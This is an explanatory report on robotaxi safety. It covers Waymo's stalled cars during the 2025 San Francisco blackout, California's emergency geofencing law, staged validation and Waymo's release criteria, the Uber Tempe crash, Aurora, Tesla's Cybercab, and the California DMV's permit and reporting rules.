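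Standing water is harder to judge. Still water can reflect a lidar pulse away from the sensor, which may leave a gap in the data, and a camera may record a reflection of the sky. Either clue can suggest water, but neither shows whether it is 3 centimetres deep or 30. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Staff who know which streets flood can exclude them before a storm, which partly makes up for what the sensors miss.

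### Stopping, and asking for help

When a Waymo car meets conditions outside its operating limits, the ADS is supposed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, the low-risk state in which a minimal risk manoeuvre ends. It also alerts the trained driver if one is aboard. California's definition of a minimal risk condition also covers a failure of the ADS. It requires a "low-risk operating condition" but doesn't require the car to be out of traffic.

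The car chooses a place to stop by combining what its sensors detect, such as an open stretch of kerb and the people nearby, with its stored three-dimensional map of the road. Waymo says that the method puts safety first, also accounts for parking law, the passenger's convenience and the effect on traffic, and is the same for ordinary drop-offs and emergencies. This is sensible on most streets, but in a traffic jam the best stopping place may be an open kerb 80 metres ahead that the car can't reach.

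A car that asks for remote assistance waits for an answer so that it can continue its trip. The assistant can look through the car's cameras, suggest a way around an obstruction, or help it through a multi-point turn. Waymo staff can also play messages to people outside, for example to ask them to back up. If that fails, a separate event response team takes charge, and roadside staff or a tow truck can retrieve the car.

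The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes between waiting and properly stopping, a difference that matters in practice when hundreds of cars pause together. Under the engineering standard SAE J3016, a level 4 automated driving system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, whereas a level 3 system may count on a person to take over. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane for an answer, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. For four years he has pressed for the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

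### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 homes and businesses were affected. Traffic lights went dark across the area, all of it well inside Waymo's geofence. Waymo had already prepared for dark signals, which its cars treat as four-way stops, as Californian drivers learn to do.

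Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC this timeline:

- At noon it detected the first dark signals. Its cars continued to carry passengers for several hours without notable trouble.
- At about 3 pm it began to bring some cars back, because the power had failed at its own premises.
- At about 5 pm requests to remote assistance rose well above their usual number.
- At about 5.55 pm it suspended the service and sped up the work of parking cars or recalling them to depots.
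- The next day it resumed, except where the power was still off.

As a precaution, a car at a dark signal would sometimes request a person's confirmation that it could go, then wait for a reply. When too many cars sent requests, replies slowed and some cars sat at junctions. Waymo says this added to congestion on already disorderly streets. Fortune described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

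Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. SFCTA appears to have counted stops as cars, since the filing's figures average about two stops per car. The 1,593 stops also include some unrelated to dark signals, such as waits behind other stationary vehicles.

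More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo presented this as reassuring, and it does show that few of the cars were broken. But the figure doesn't account for how long a stop lasted, so it would include a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes before driving off. When the city's supervisors asked in March 2026 how long cars had obstructed traffic, Waymo declined to say. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, which is needed to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

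The harm to emergency services is better documented, though still not fully. SFCTA lists 63 manual retrievals, at least two of them by first responders. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFMTA, which runs the city's streets and public transport, told the CPUC of three events that directly affected the fire department, but warned that the city's records could not give a complete account.

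### Why safe stops added up to a hazard

One car that waits 30 seconds for confirmation at a junction with a dead signal does little harm, because the drivers behind can go round it, while a wrong move could cause a serious crash. On an ordinary day, a dead signal in one district is unrelated to what cars encounter in another, so requests reach the staff at a fairly steady rate.

The blackout removed that independence. A single fault led hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason within the same few hours. Waits can then grow much faster than demand, as an invented example shows. If assistants can answer ten requests a minute and nine arrive, most cars get a reply within seconds. If demand rises by a third, to twelve a minute, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

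Stopped robotaxis can then block each other, as Smith noticed in images of the blackout. If five of them stand nose to tail and all request help, only answering the front car's request will get any of them moving. Staff who take the requests in random order will reach that car third on average, after two answers that don't get any car moving. Smith suggests that the industry often has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity, so delays can grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He recommends treating the cars as parts of one system.

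Soon after the event, Smith suggested that the cars might instead have lost contact with the staff altogether or rejected the advice they got. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) gives the first explanation some support, since it reported that the outage had affected mobile networks as well as traffic signals. But Waymo's account to the CPUC describes slow replies and doesn't mention lost contact, so it fits the overloaded queue best. That account comes from the company, and nobody outside it has published the request logs.

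The same surge in requests for help from cars also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, which people were calling to get those cars moved. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. City officials finally made contact after Mayor Daniel Lurie called the company personally.

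### What Waymo changed

In the days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It described the confirmation requests as a precaution from Waymo's early deployment that no longer suited a fleet of its size. By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes. An alarm now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act earlier. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells every car there that a dark signal is probably due to a power cut, so the cars ask for fewer confirmations.

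Marking the region addresses the cause directly, because one decision replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. It also removes some of the checking that those confirmations provided. If a lorry hides a working signal from a car in a marked region, the car may be quicker to treat the signal as dark. Waymo would need to test for that mistake, and it hasn't said publicly how it did so.

Deciding when to withdraw the cars is harder than raising the alarm. Waymo suspended service nearly six hours after the first signals went dark. A rule to take cars off the road once, say, 50 signals were dark might have taken effect by mid-afternoon. It would also have ended a service that, by Waymo's account, was working at the time, while people still needed to get home. Suspending service also doesn't clear the streets at once. Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves, partly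 to avoid adding them all to traffic at the same time.

In its January filing, Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. But at the March hearing, Sam Cooper, a project manager, conceded that the company "did not perform well" in the outage. Waymo said it had since set up a permanent line of communication for large events and a way of ranking urgent problems.

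### The emergency geofencing message

California had already legislated for part of this problem. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw) has let emergency officials, including dispatchers, police officers and other first responders, order driverless cars away from a place. They can send this order, called an emergency geofencing message, by any common means of communication and identify the place by address, junction or coordinates. The message must include an initial duration, which the official can extend.

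The company has to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving an official's message. This deadline applies only to the company's instruction, and the law sets no time by which the cars must be gone. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* summarises the duty as a direction to leave within two minutes, which is easy to misread as a deadline for the cars. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that was several streets away when the official sent the message could reach the scene before the instruction is due.

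The DMV's own regulation was stricter in draft. It prohibited driverless operation in the area until the public agency allowed travel to resume, as a version with marked revisions shows (California DMV, 2026). Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the DMV agreed and deleted it. Under the final rule, the restriction lasts for the period the official sets, so an official who is busy at a fire has to remember to extend it. A company that ignores an order risks permit restrictions or suspension, according to a DMV statement quoted in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

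The same section of the code requires companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The 53-minute hold during the blackout was more than a hundred times as long as that limit. The operator who answers must be able to immobilise a car, have it move as the official directs, or let the official move it.

These powers suit a burning building or a crime scene, where a few cars have to keep away from a few streets, better than a blackout across a third of a city. An order to leave would have sent hundreds of cars at once through junctions with no working traffic lights, and a car stuck in a queue can't obey it. So far there is little public evidence of how the orders work in practice. The best-documented exclusions in San Francisco since July have been for planned events, and news accounts of them don't mention an emergency message.

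### Planned exclusions at two public events

Three days after the law took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. Robotaxis stalled in travel lanes and buses got stuck behind them, even though the city had planned ahead and a geofence was in place, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Some of the stalled cars had flat batteries. Tow trucks had to get through the same traffic to reach them, and some removals took three to four hours.

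Waymo's blackout remedy could not have helped much here, because crowds and closed roads caused the problem, not traffic signals. People leaving the show also spread the disruption well beyond any exclusion zone around the event. Such a zone may even concentrate robotaxis at its edge, where passengers who can't get a car inside walk out to meet one. In July, Lurie asked the state to require companies to prove through testing that their cars can handle large public events. He also wanted companies to reroute their cars in real time during emergencies and share live data with the city.

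For Fleet Week in October, the city restricted Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, across a larger area that included much of the Marina District and the Embarcadero and all of the Presidio. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reported that officials based the restrictions on lessons from July and that the city had never geofenced Fleet Week before, though it often geofences other large events.

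San Francisco's Fleet Week restriction on robotaxis ran from 10 am to 6 pm on each of three days. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reported both that robotaxis could not enter the area and that the boundaries applied to pick-ups and drop-offs. A ban on entry keeps out empty cars too, whereas under a ban on only pick-ups and drop-offs, the planner could still route a car through the crowd.

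## How does a company decide that a car may drive without a human inside?

Simulated tests and a geofence reduce the chance that a car meets something it can't handle, but a company still has to decide when that chance is small enough to remove the safety driver. Most developers approach the decision in stages, so that if they miss a fault at one stage, they can find it at the next, before the car has driven far or carried many people.

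### The usual stages

| Stage | Who is on board | What the company measures | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Collisions, near misses and broken traffic rules in chosen scenarios | More collisions than a human reference model has |
| Closed course | Test staff | Braking, steering, detection distances, responses to deliberate faults | A backup system that fails, or a result that contradicts the simulator |
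| Public roads with a safety driver | A trained driver | Collisions, takeovers and the likely outcome of each takeover | A predicted crash rate above the target |
| Driverless trips without the public | Employees, or nobody | Unnecessary stops, requests for remote assistance, cars that staff have to retrieve | Cars that block traffic or that staff can't recover quickly |
| Limited public service | Selected passengers | The same, over more varied trips | An injury, or a new kind of failure |
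| Wider service | Anyone | Crash rates and rare failures | Results worse than the company predicted |

Companies rarely publish the thresholds that would stop them, so the last column gives reasonable grounds for stopping, not any one company's rules.

On a closed course, engineers can deliberately cause faults. Waymo's cars have backup brakes and steering, which the company tests there in both normal and faulty conditions. They also have a second computer that can stop the car safely if the main one fails. Waymo uses the course to check the simulator's assumptions too, such as how quickly the car slows under hard braking.

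The later stages overlap. By September 2020, three years after Waymo began carrying passengers around Phoenix, its cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those miles were without a safety driver. Early that year, the company gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week there, of which 5 to 10 per cent, or at most about 200, were driverless.

*Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* describes a recent example of the sequence. Staff mapped the streets and adapted the software to local conditions, and the cars then drove for months with specialists on board. In 2026 Waymo began driverless trips, initially for employees only. A spokesman, Chris Bonelli, said Waymo would open the service to the public only after it had validated the technology in the city and its local operations were ready. Employees know that they are taking part in a test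 and can report what went wrong, but pedestrians and other drivers share the road with the cars from the first day of public testing without having agreed to it.

### The safety driver in Tempe

The safety driver is there to protect those people, but that protection can fail. At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own ADS killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019) found failings in the software, the safety driver and the company.

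The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car, at 45 miles an hour, was about 113 metres away. According to Fortune (2019), the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times, and was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians. Classification matters because prediction software usually predicts that a vehicle will follow its lane and that a pedestrian will cross it. The software never predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

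By the time the car detected that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set. The design did not allow emergency braking just to soften an impact, and relied on the operator instead. This gave up a real benefit, because one second of braking at 7 metres per second squared would cut a car's speed from 45 miles an hour to about 29. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

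The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact, when the car was roughly 20 metres from Herzberg. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 59 metres to stop from 45 miles an hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

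It also found that the company had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed the road illegally and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgment.

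A safety driver's complacency can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose an ADS makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and an alert safety driver misses one error in 100. One uncorrected error then occurs every million miles. If engineers make the software ten times better, but the driver grows so used to it that she misses one error in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors is still one per million miles. A company therefore has to monitor its safety drivers as well as its software. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking and warning systems available while its ADS was driving, so that the operator was no longer the only backup.

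### Why takeover counts are a weak measure

Takeovers per thousand miles are an imperfect measure of whether a car can do without its safety driver, because they depend on the roads and the driver as well as the software. In an invented example, two companies each drive 100,000 miles. One tests in quiet suburbs and records five takeovers, two of which prevented a crash. The other tests downtown, tells its drivers to step in early and records 50 takeovers, one of which prevented a crash. The suburban company had a tenth as many takeovers, but its software would have crashed twice as often without a safety driver. Even the numbers of prevented crashes are too small to rank the companies reliably.

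A count of takeovers also leaves out errors that the driver failed to notice. The Tempe car had gone about 19 minutes without a takeover until a fraction of a second before the crash. A company can lower its count by choosing easier roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they step in, which makes the testing more dangerous.

Waymo partly addresses this by simulating what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, which separates necessary interventions from cautious ones. The simulations miss errors that nobody noticed at the time, though engineers can look for those in the recordings. Besides collisions, Waymo also checks whether the car can complete trips without a driver and whether it obeys traffic rules.

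### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's fullest published account of how it approves a release. It sets out twelve criteria that the company uses to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Industry standards define safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows for some remaining risk.

| Criterion | What reviewers check | Main evidence |
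|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have found the hazards that could come from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above the risk target | Engineering analysis |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do | Threat analysis and live incidents |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes a measurable check, and how much risk comes from those that don't | Engineering tests, with feedback from use |
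| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Whether the ADS matches a reference driver in conflicts that others start | Mostly simulation |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | How the expected crash rate at each level of severity compares with a human benchmark | Real collisions and near misses, plus simulated outcomes |
| 6. Impeded progress | How often and for how long cars will stop improperly, get stranded or drive too slowly | Predictions from testing and earlier service |
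| 7. Rules of the road | Whether the ADS obeys traffic law in test scenarios and in general driving | Scenario tests, plus road data or simulated driving |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | How the ADS behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Notable events from all the criteria |
| 9. High severity | Whether tests cover foreseeable scenarios that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up | Scenario coverage and predicted outcomes |
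| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst that each known bug could plausibly do, and whether engineers have dealt with it | Bugs found on the road and in simulation |
| 11. Risk management | What risk comes from missing or weak requirements, and whether staff resolve it on time | Gaps between intended behaviour and observed or simulated behaviour |
| 12. Field safety | Whether staff find and act on new dangers in cars already in service | Road data |

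Of the twelve criteria, only collision avoidance testing relies mainly on simulation, and only field safety relies on road data alone. Most of the others combine simulation and road data or depend on engineering analysis. An error in the simulator could therefore affect several criteria at once, even though they are listed separately.

Waymo also uses data from earlier releases that remain "behaviorally relevant" to predict the collision rate. This means the company doesn't have to start collecting evidence from zero after every software change, but somebody has to judge which old miles still count. Reviewers look at how confident they can be in the comparison with human drivers, whether the new release does worse than previous ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

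Impeded progress covers the kind of trouble Waymo's cars caused during the San Francisco blackout. Reviewers compare expected stops with target rates, which they set according to the planned fleet size. But a surge like that one may not show up in an average rate, which is the same whether the stops are spread over a month or all happen on one evening.

For high-severity risks, the rate at which new dangerous scenarios turn up gives some idea of how many remain unknown, much like the Good–Turing estimate. Other criteria measure whether staff have finished a process, such as closing bugs or completing a hazard analysis. Finishing the process shows that engineers have dealt with the dangers they listed, so its value depends on how complete the list was.

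### Who approves a release

Each method has a specialist who oversees it, recommends its targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from safety, engineering and product teams, makes the decision. It also approves the targets before the review begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

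When the board approves a release, it also decides how to deploy it. The board can leave a new ability, such as driving in denser fog, out of the ODD. It can also introduce the release gradually, cap the fleet's miles and divide them between cities. Suppose the best estimate for a release is one serious injury per 10 million miles, but the evidence can't rule out one per 2 million. With a cap of a million miles, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.1 on the best estimate and 0.5 on the pessimistic one. The cap limits the harm that can occur before the company discovers that its estimate was wrong, though it doesn't make any single mile safer.

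Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one score, so the board weighs the criteria together, and none automatically overrides the rest. A single event can still block a release or restrict a service, and they report that both have happened. This approach lets reviewers respond to a danger that no formula anticipated, but it also gives executives room to approve a release despite a weak result. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens, because the paper includes no numerical targets.

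Its authors, all Waymo employees, admit other limits. They don't consider the twelve criteria sufficient without good engineering and safety management, which the paper doesn't cover. Some criteria are more mature than others, and new ones usually begin as background information with no formal weight. The authors expect the list to change, and they want industry and regulators to agree first on which measures to use and then on minimum benchmarks.

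The people who write Waymo's safety case work separately from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. All of them work for a company that earns more when it deploys more cars, but Waymo has also announced independent audits of its safety case and remote assistance programmes.

### New software

Each approval applies to one configuration of software and hardware, in a particular vehicle and for a particular use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* names three changes that call for a new review: safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms.

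Software changes most often, and a phased rollout lets Waymo compare its predictions with results on the road before every car has the new version. Its California fleet drove about 360,000 miles a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a new release has a fault that shows up once every 100,000 miles and 5 per cent of that fleet runs it, the fault has about a 72 per cent chance of appearing within a week. If the whole fleet runs it, the fault appears about 25 times in that week. A small first phase limits the harm but takes longer to reveal the same fault, and a fault that shows up once in 10 million miles will almost certainly go undetected in that phase.

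### A new city

In a new city, Waymo compares the car's driving with "a proven baseline" from places it already serves, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary. Waymo reports in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that it finds fewer peculiarities with each city. This is plausible, since most streets resemble streets elsewhere, but testing is most likely to miss rare local features.

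Denver is a recent example. Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025) reported that the cars arrived in September 2025. On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that driverless trips for employees would soon begin there, and it admitted its first public passengers on 1 September. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) reported that the service had dozens of cars and covered 60 square miles. Tens of thousands of people had joined the waiting list, and Waymo invited them gradually.

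The year of testing included a winter, but with a specialist on board, so Denver's first winter of driverless service comes after the public launch. Axios also reported that some of the cars had trouble with roadworks on Colfax Avenue. An earlier approval of the software could not have shown how it would handle that site, which is one reason to start with a small fleet.

### A new vehicle

When Waymo moves its automated driving system to another vehicle, much of what the software has learned about traffic still applies, but the sensors sit in different places and the car brakes and turns differently. A lidar on a lower roof, for instance, has a worse view over parked cars. Favarò and colleagues say a new vehicle model or set of sensors may need reviews beyond the usual criteria.

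Waymo began the sequence again with the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Levin (2025) reported in *Waymo's Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Hit The Road For Testing* that people began driving the cars manually in San Francisco in November 2025. On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that the cars were starting to drive themselves with a specialist present. It described this phase as a way to validate the technology for driverless use.

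Waymo's other new vehicle, the Ojai, uses the same sixth-generation ADS and was further along. Response.jp's *グーグル「ウェイモ」、第6世代自動運転システムで完全自律走行を開始* (2026) reported in February that the Ojai was starting driverless operation, with rides for employees and their guests. Fox News' *Would you ride in Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi?* reported that the next step was free rides for selected members of the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where Waymo already had a service. Using familiar cities helps engineers tell whether a problem comes from the vehicle or the streets. Evidence from the Ojai should shorten the IONIQ 5's path to driverless operation, but it can't show how well the Hyundai's own brakes and sensor positions work.

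Motional, which Hyundai controls, already runs driverless IONIQ 5s. On 2 December 2026 it removed the safety drivers from cars that had been carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas since March, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Dnistran, in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*, describes a handful of cars that operate from noon to 10 pm in chosen districts. Motional had driven more than a million autonomous miles in the city, about a quarter of the injury-free distance needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do. Motional must therefore have relied on other evidence too. Its approval has almost no bearing on Waymo's IONIQ 5, which has different sensors and software.

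### Aurora's trucks

Aurora makes a similar decision route by route. It requires itself to close its safety case before driving without a person at the wheel, and it has used the same framework for night driving and for routes to El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo. Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, describes four major software releases after April 2025. The first supported only daytime driving between Dallas and Houston, and later ones added night driving and routes further west.

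Companies have a commercial reason to remove the human driver. Aurora's trucks cover the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours, while federal rules limit a human driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour rest.

Aurora disagreed with PACCAR, the manufacturer of its trucks, about whether the cab should be empty. Weeks after the first driverless trips in 2025, PACCAR asked for an observer in the driver's seat while prototype parts were in use, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*. Aurora said the request had nothing to do with safety or technical problems, and that the observer did not interact with the truck while it drove itself. If so, the observer was a passenger and the trips were driverless. But PACCAR's request for someone in the driver's seat suggests that it saw some value in having a person near the controls.

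In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, built on a different manufacturer's vehicle, with nobody in the front seats. A roadside assistance worker may still ride in the back (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved operation without an observer, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited in FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

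Aurora also commissioned an outside audit. Over three months, the engineering firm Edge Case reviewed the structure of the safety case and a sample of the evidence, and judged the case well structured and in line with good practice. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* reports that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora says he had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings. This kind of audit can expose a missing argument or an unsupported claim, but it doesn't measure how often the trucks would crash.

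Their driving record doesn't settle that question either. Early in 2026 Aurora claimed a perfect safety record over more than 250,000 driverless miles, but a human driver with the average American crash rate would have about a 62 per cent chance of covering 250,000 miles without a reported crash. Aurora had reached nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June, still far too few to draw any conclusions about deaths.

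Some opponents object to the state rules that allow self-driving trucks on the road, regardless of a company's own evidence. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters union sued to have California's rules repealed, and that days later the state issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks to Aurora and Kodiak.

### Tesla's monitors and the Cybercab

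Tesla opened its Austin service in 2025 with employees in the cars to monitor them. Some news reports call the service driverless from the start, but the company's cars still had safety operators on board as late as November 2025, according to *Waymo removes safety drivers in Miami ahead of 2026 launch*. On 3 September 2026, Tesla deployed its first Cybercabs in Austin, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a safety operator could not drive them from inside.

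Tesla argues that the Cybercab is a better and cheaper robotaxi because it is designed around the passenger and has no equipment for a driver. Speakers at the launch also said it was safer than a human driver. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reported that the event was closed to the media and that details of the deployment were sparse. Tesla does not appear to have published acceptance criteria like Waymo's or an outside audit like Aurora's, so outsiders can't tell what evidence it relied on when it removed the monitors. There was reason for caution, since videos from the service's first months had shown cars braking suddenly and one driving in an opposing lane.

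The day after the launch, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering about 1,000 Cybercabs. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency wants to know how Tesla concluded that the Cybercab meets federal standards, including whether it assumed that some of them don't apply. These standards concern equipment such as brake pedals and mirrors, so a finding either way would not show whether the ADS drives safely.

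A manufacturer whose vehicle doesn't meet the standards can apply for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's Zoox obtained one in August. Tesla had not applied, and its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said the limit would not affect the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety thinks the car doesn't comply under any reasonable reading of the rules, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Philip Koopman expects Tesla to test the limits of the rules, and he also questions the use of AI-generated test scenes. Tesla kept registering driverless cars in Texas after the inquiry opened.

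The Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel and pedals also makes it harder to return to testing with a human driver. When Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in November, it could continue testing there with specialists at the wheel. Tesla could do the same with its Model Y robotaxis, which still have both controls, but it would first need to fit a Cybercab with temporary ones.

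## What do regulators require before and after approval?

A company that has decided its cars can drive without a human may still need a government's permission. California adopted new rules for this on 28 April 2026, and the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. Robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

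### Three permits in sequence

The California DMV sets out its rules in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Before driving on public roads, a company must test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain (ODD) as closely as practicable. A driverless service then needs three permits.

| Permit | In the driver's seat | Paying customers | Miles on public roads before the company can apply |
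|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A safety driver | No | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | No | 50,000 with a safety driver (heavy vehicles: 500,000) |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | Yes | A further 50,000 without one (heavy vehicles: 500,000) |

Heavy vehicles are those rated at 10,001 pounds or more. At each stage, a truck developer can drive up to 400,000 of the required 500,000 miles outside California, as long as it gives the DMV the same reports it would have to file for miles driven in the state. Aurora could therefore count some of its Texas mileage.

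The company has to drive these miles "throughout" the ODD, but the regulations set no minimum for each type of road. A robotaxi company that wanted to serve both streets and freeways could arguably comply by driving 49,000 miles on streets and 1,000 on freeways. The DMV can ask for more data if it is concerned about that split.

For light vehicles, 50,000 miles of testing can reveal only gross faults. Even 500,000 miles without a crash would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the crash rate is below about one per 167,000 miles. The DMV therefore has to base its decision largely on the safety case.

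### What the safety case has to cover

The company must give the DMV a comprehensive description of its safety case at every stage. The description has to address at least 14 topics:

- **The vehicle and its use:** the intended service, the ODD, the system's design and how the ADS fits into the vehicle.
- **Testing:** how the company validates the system and deals with failed tests.
- **People:** how the car communicates with them, how remote staff support it, how first responders deal with it, and how the company limits misuse by passengers.
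- **Operations:** safety management, maintenance, cybersecurity, incident response, and what happens after a crash.

Some of these requirements are firmer than others. The regulation requires the company to state the average and maximum delay between the car and its remote staff, but the company's description of its testing only "may include" how the tests cover known and unknown unsafe scenarios. The company can therefore say little about the gaps in its catalogue of scenarios, even though reviewers most need detail there.

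The California DMV also asks companies to describe their evidence instead of submitting all of it. In its statement of reasons, the DMV explains that the full evidence may be long and highly technical, and that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems. Companies must state which standards and methods they used. A reviewer might therefore read that a company compared its simulator with real-world driving, but not see the comparison. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts, but the regulations set no procedure like the EU's for judging whether a simulation toolchain is credible.

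To get a deployment permit, the company must have tested its ADS enough to satisfy the DMV that it "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The earlier standard was whether the vehicles were safe to operate. The new standard is more realistic, since no vehicle is free of risk, but the regulations don't define "unreasonable", and Covington concludes that the DMV has substantial discretion. The company must also certify that it is satisfied that the vehicles are safe, and sign its submissions under penalty of perjury.

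### Seven changes that need fresh approval

A company with a driverless permit has to apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

1. a different level of automation
2. a new type of road
3. an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in maximum speed
4. a new geographic area
5. different days or hours of operation
6. the removal of a restriction, such as one on weather
7. a new make or model of vehicle

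For a light vehicle, each application requires an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles, not counting simulated miles. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in five days, so the paperwork and the DMV's review will probably take longer than the driving. Under a deployment permit, the company can support the updated safety case with data from road testing or "virtual simulation".

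Software updates aren't on the list of changes that require a new application. The DMV records the software version of each test vehicle and can suspend a company for deploying undisclosed functions. But a company could retrain its perception network and install it across an approved fleet without a new application, as long as the area, roads and other listed conditions stayed the same. Requiring approval for every release would delay urgent fixes, but without that requirement, the permit covers a series of software versions, most of which did not exist when the DMV granted it.

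### What companies report

Companies send the DMV the same crash reports they send to NHTSA. The state requirement continues even if NHTSA withdraws its order. Companies also report their mileage and each "immobilization", monthly during testing and quarterly after deployment.

An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane that requires someone to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Only about 60 of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout would seem to qualify. The rest would not, however long the car blocked a junction, because it eventually drove on by itself.

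During testing, companies also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles an hour. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The company must name the kind of object that triggered the braking, and one option is "no recognized object". Several such reports from the same place would suggest that the software is braking for something that isn't there.

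The DMV no longer requires companies to report every takeover. After companies lobbied for the change, it decided that the old count was a poor measure of safety because it included precautionary takeovers. Companies now report takeovers that respond to a "system failure", a malfunction that stops the ADS from driving reliably. They must report these failures even if their simulations predict that no crash would have happened without the takeover. But each company still decides what counts as a failure. If a safety driver brakes because the car is heading into a closed lane, the company's engineers could call this either a malfunction or a precautionary takeover.

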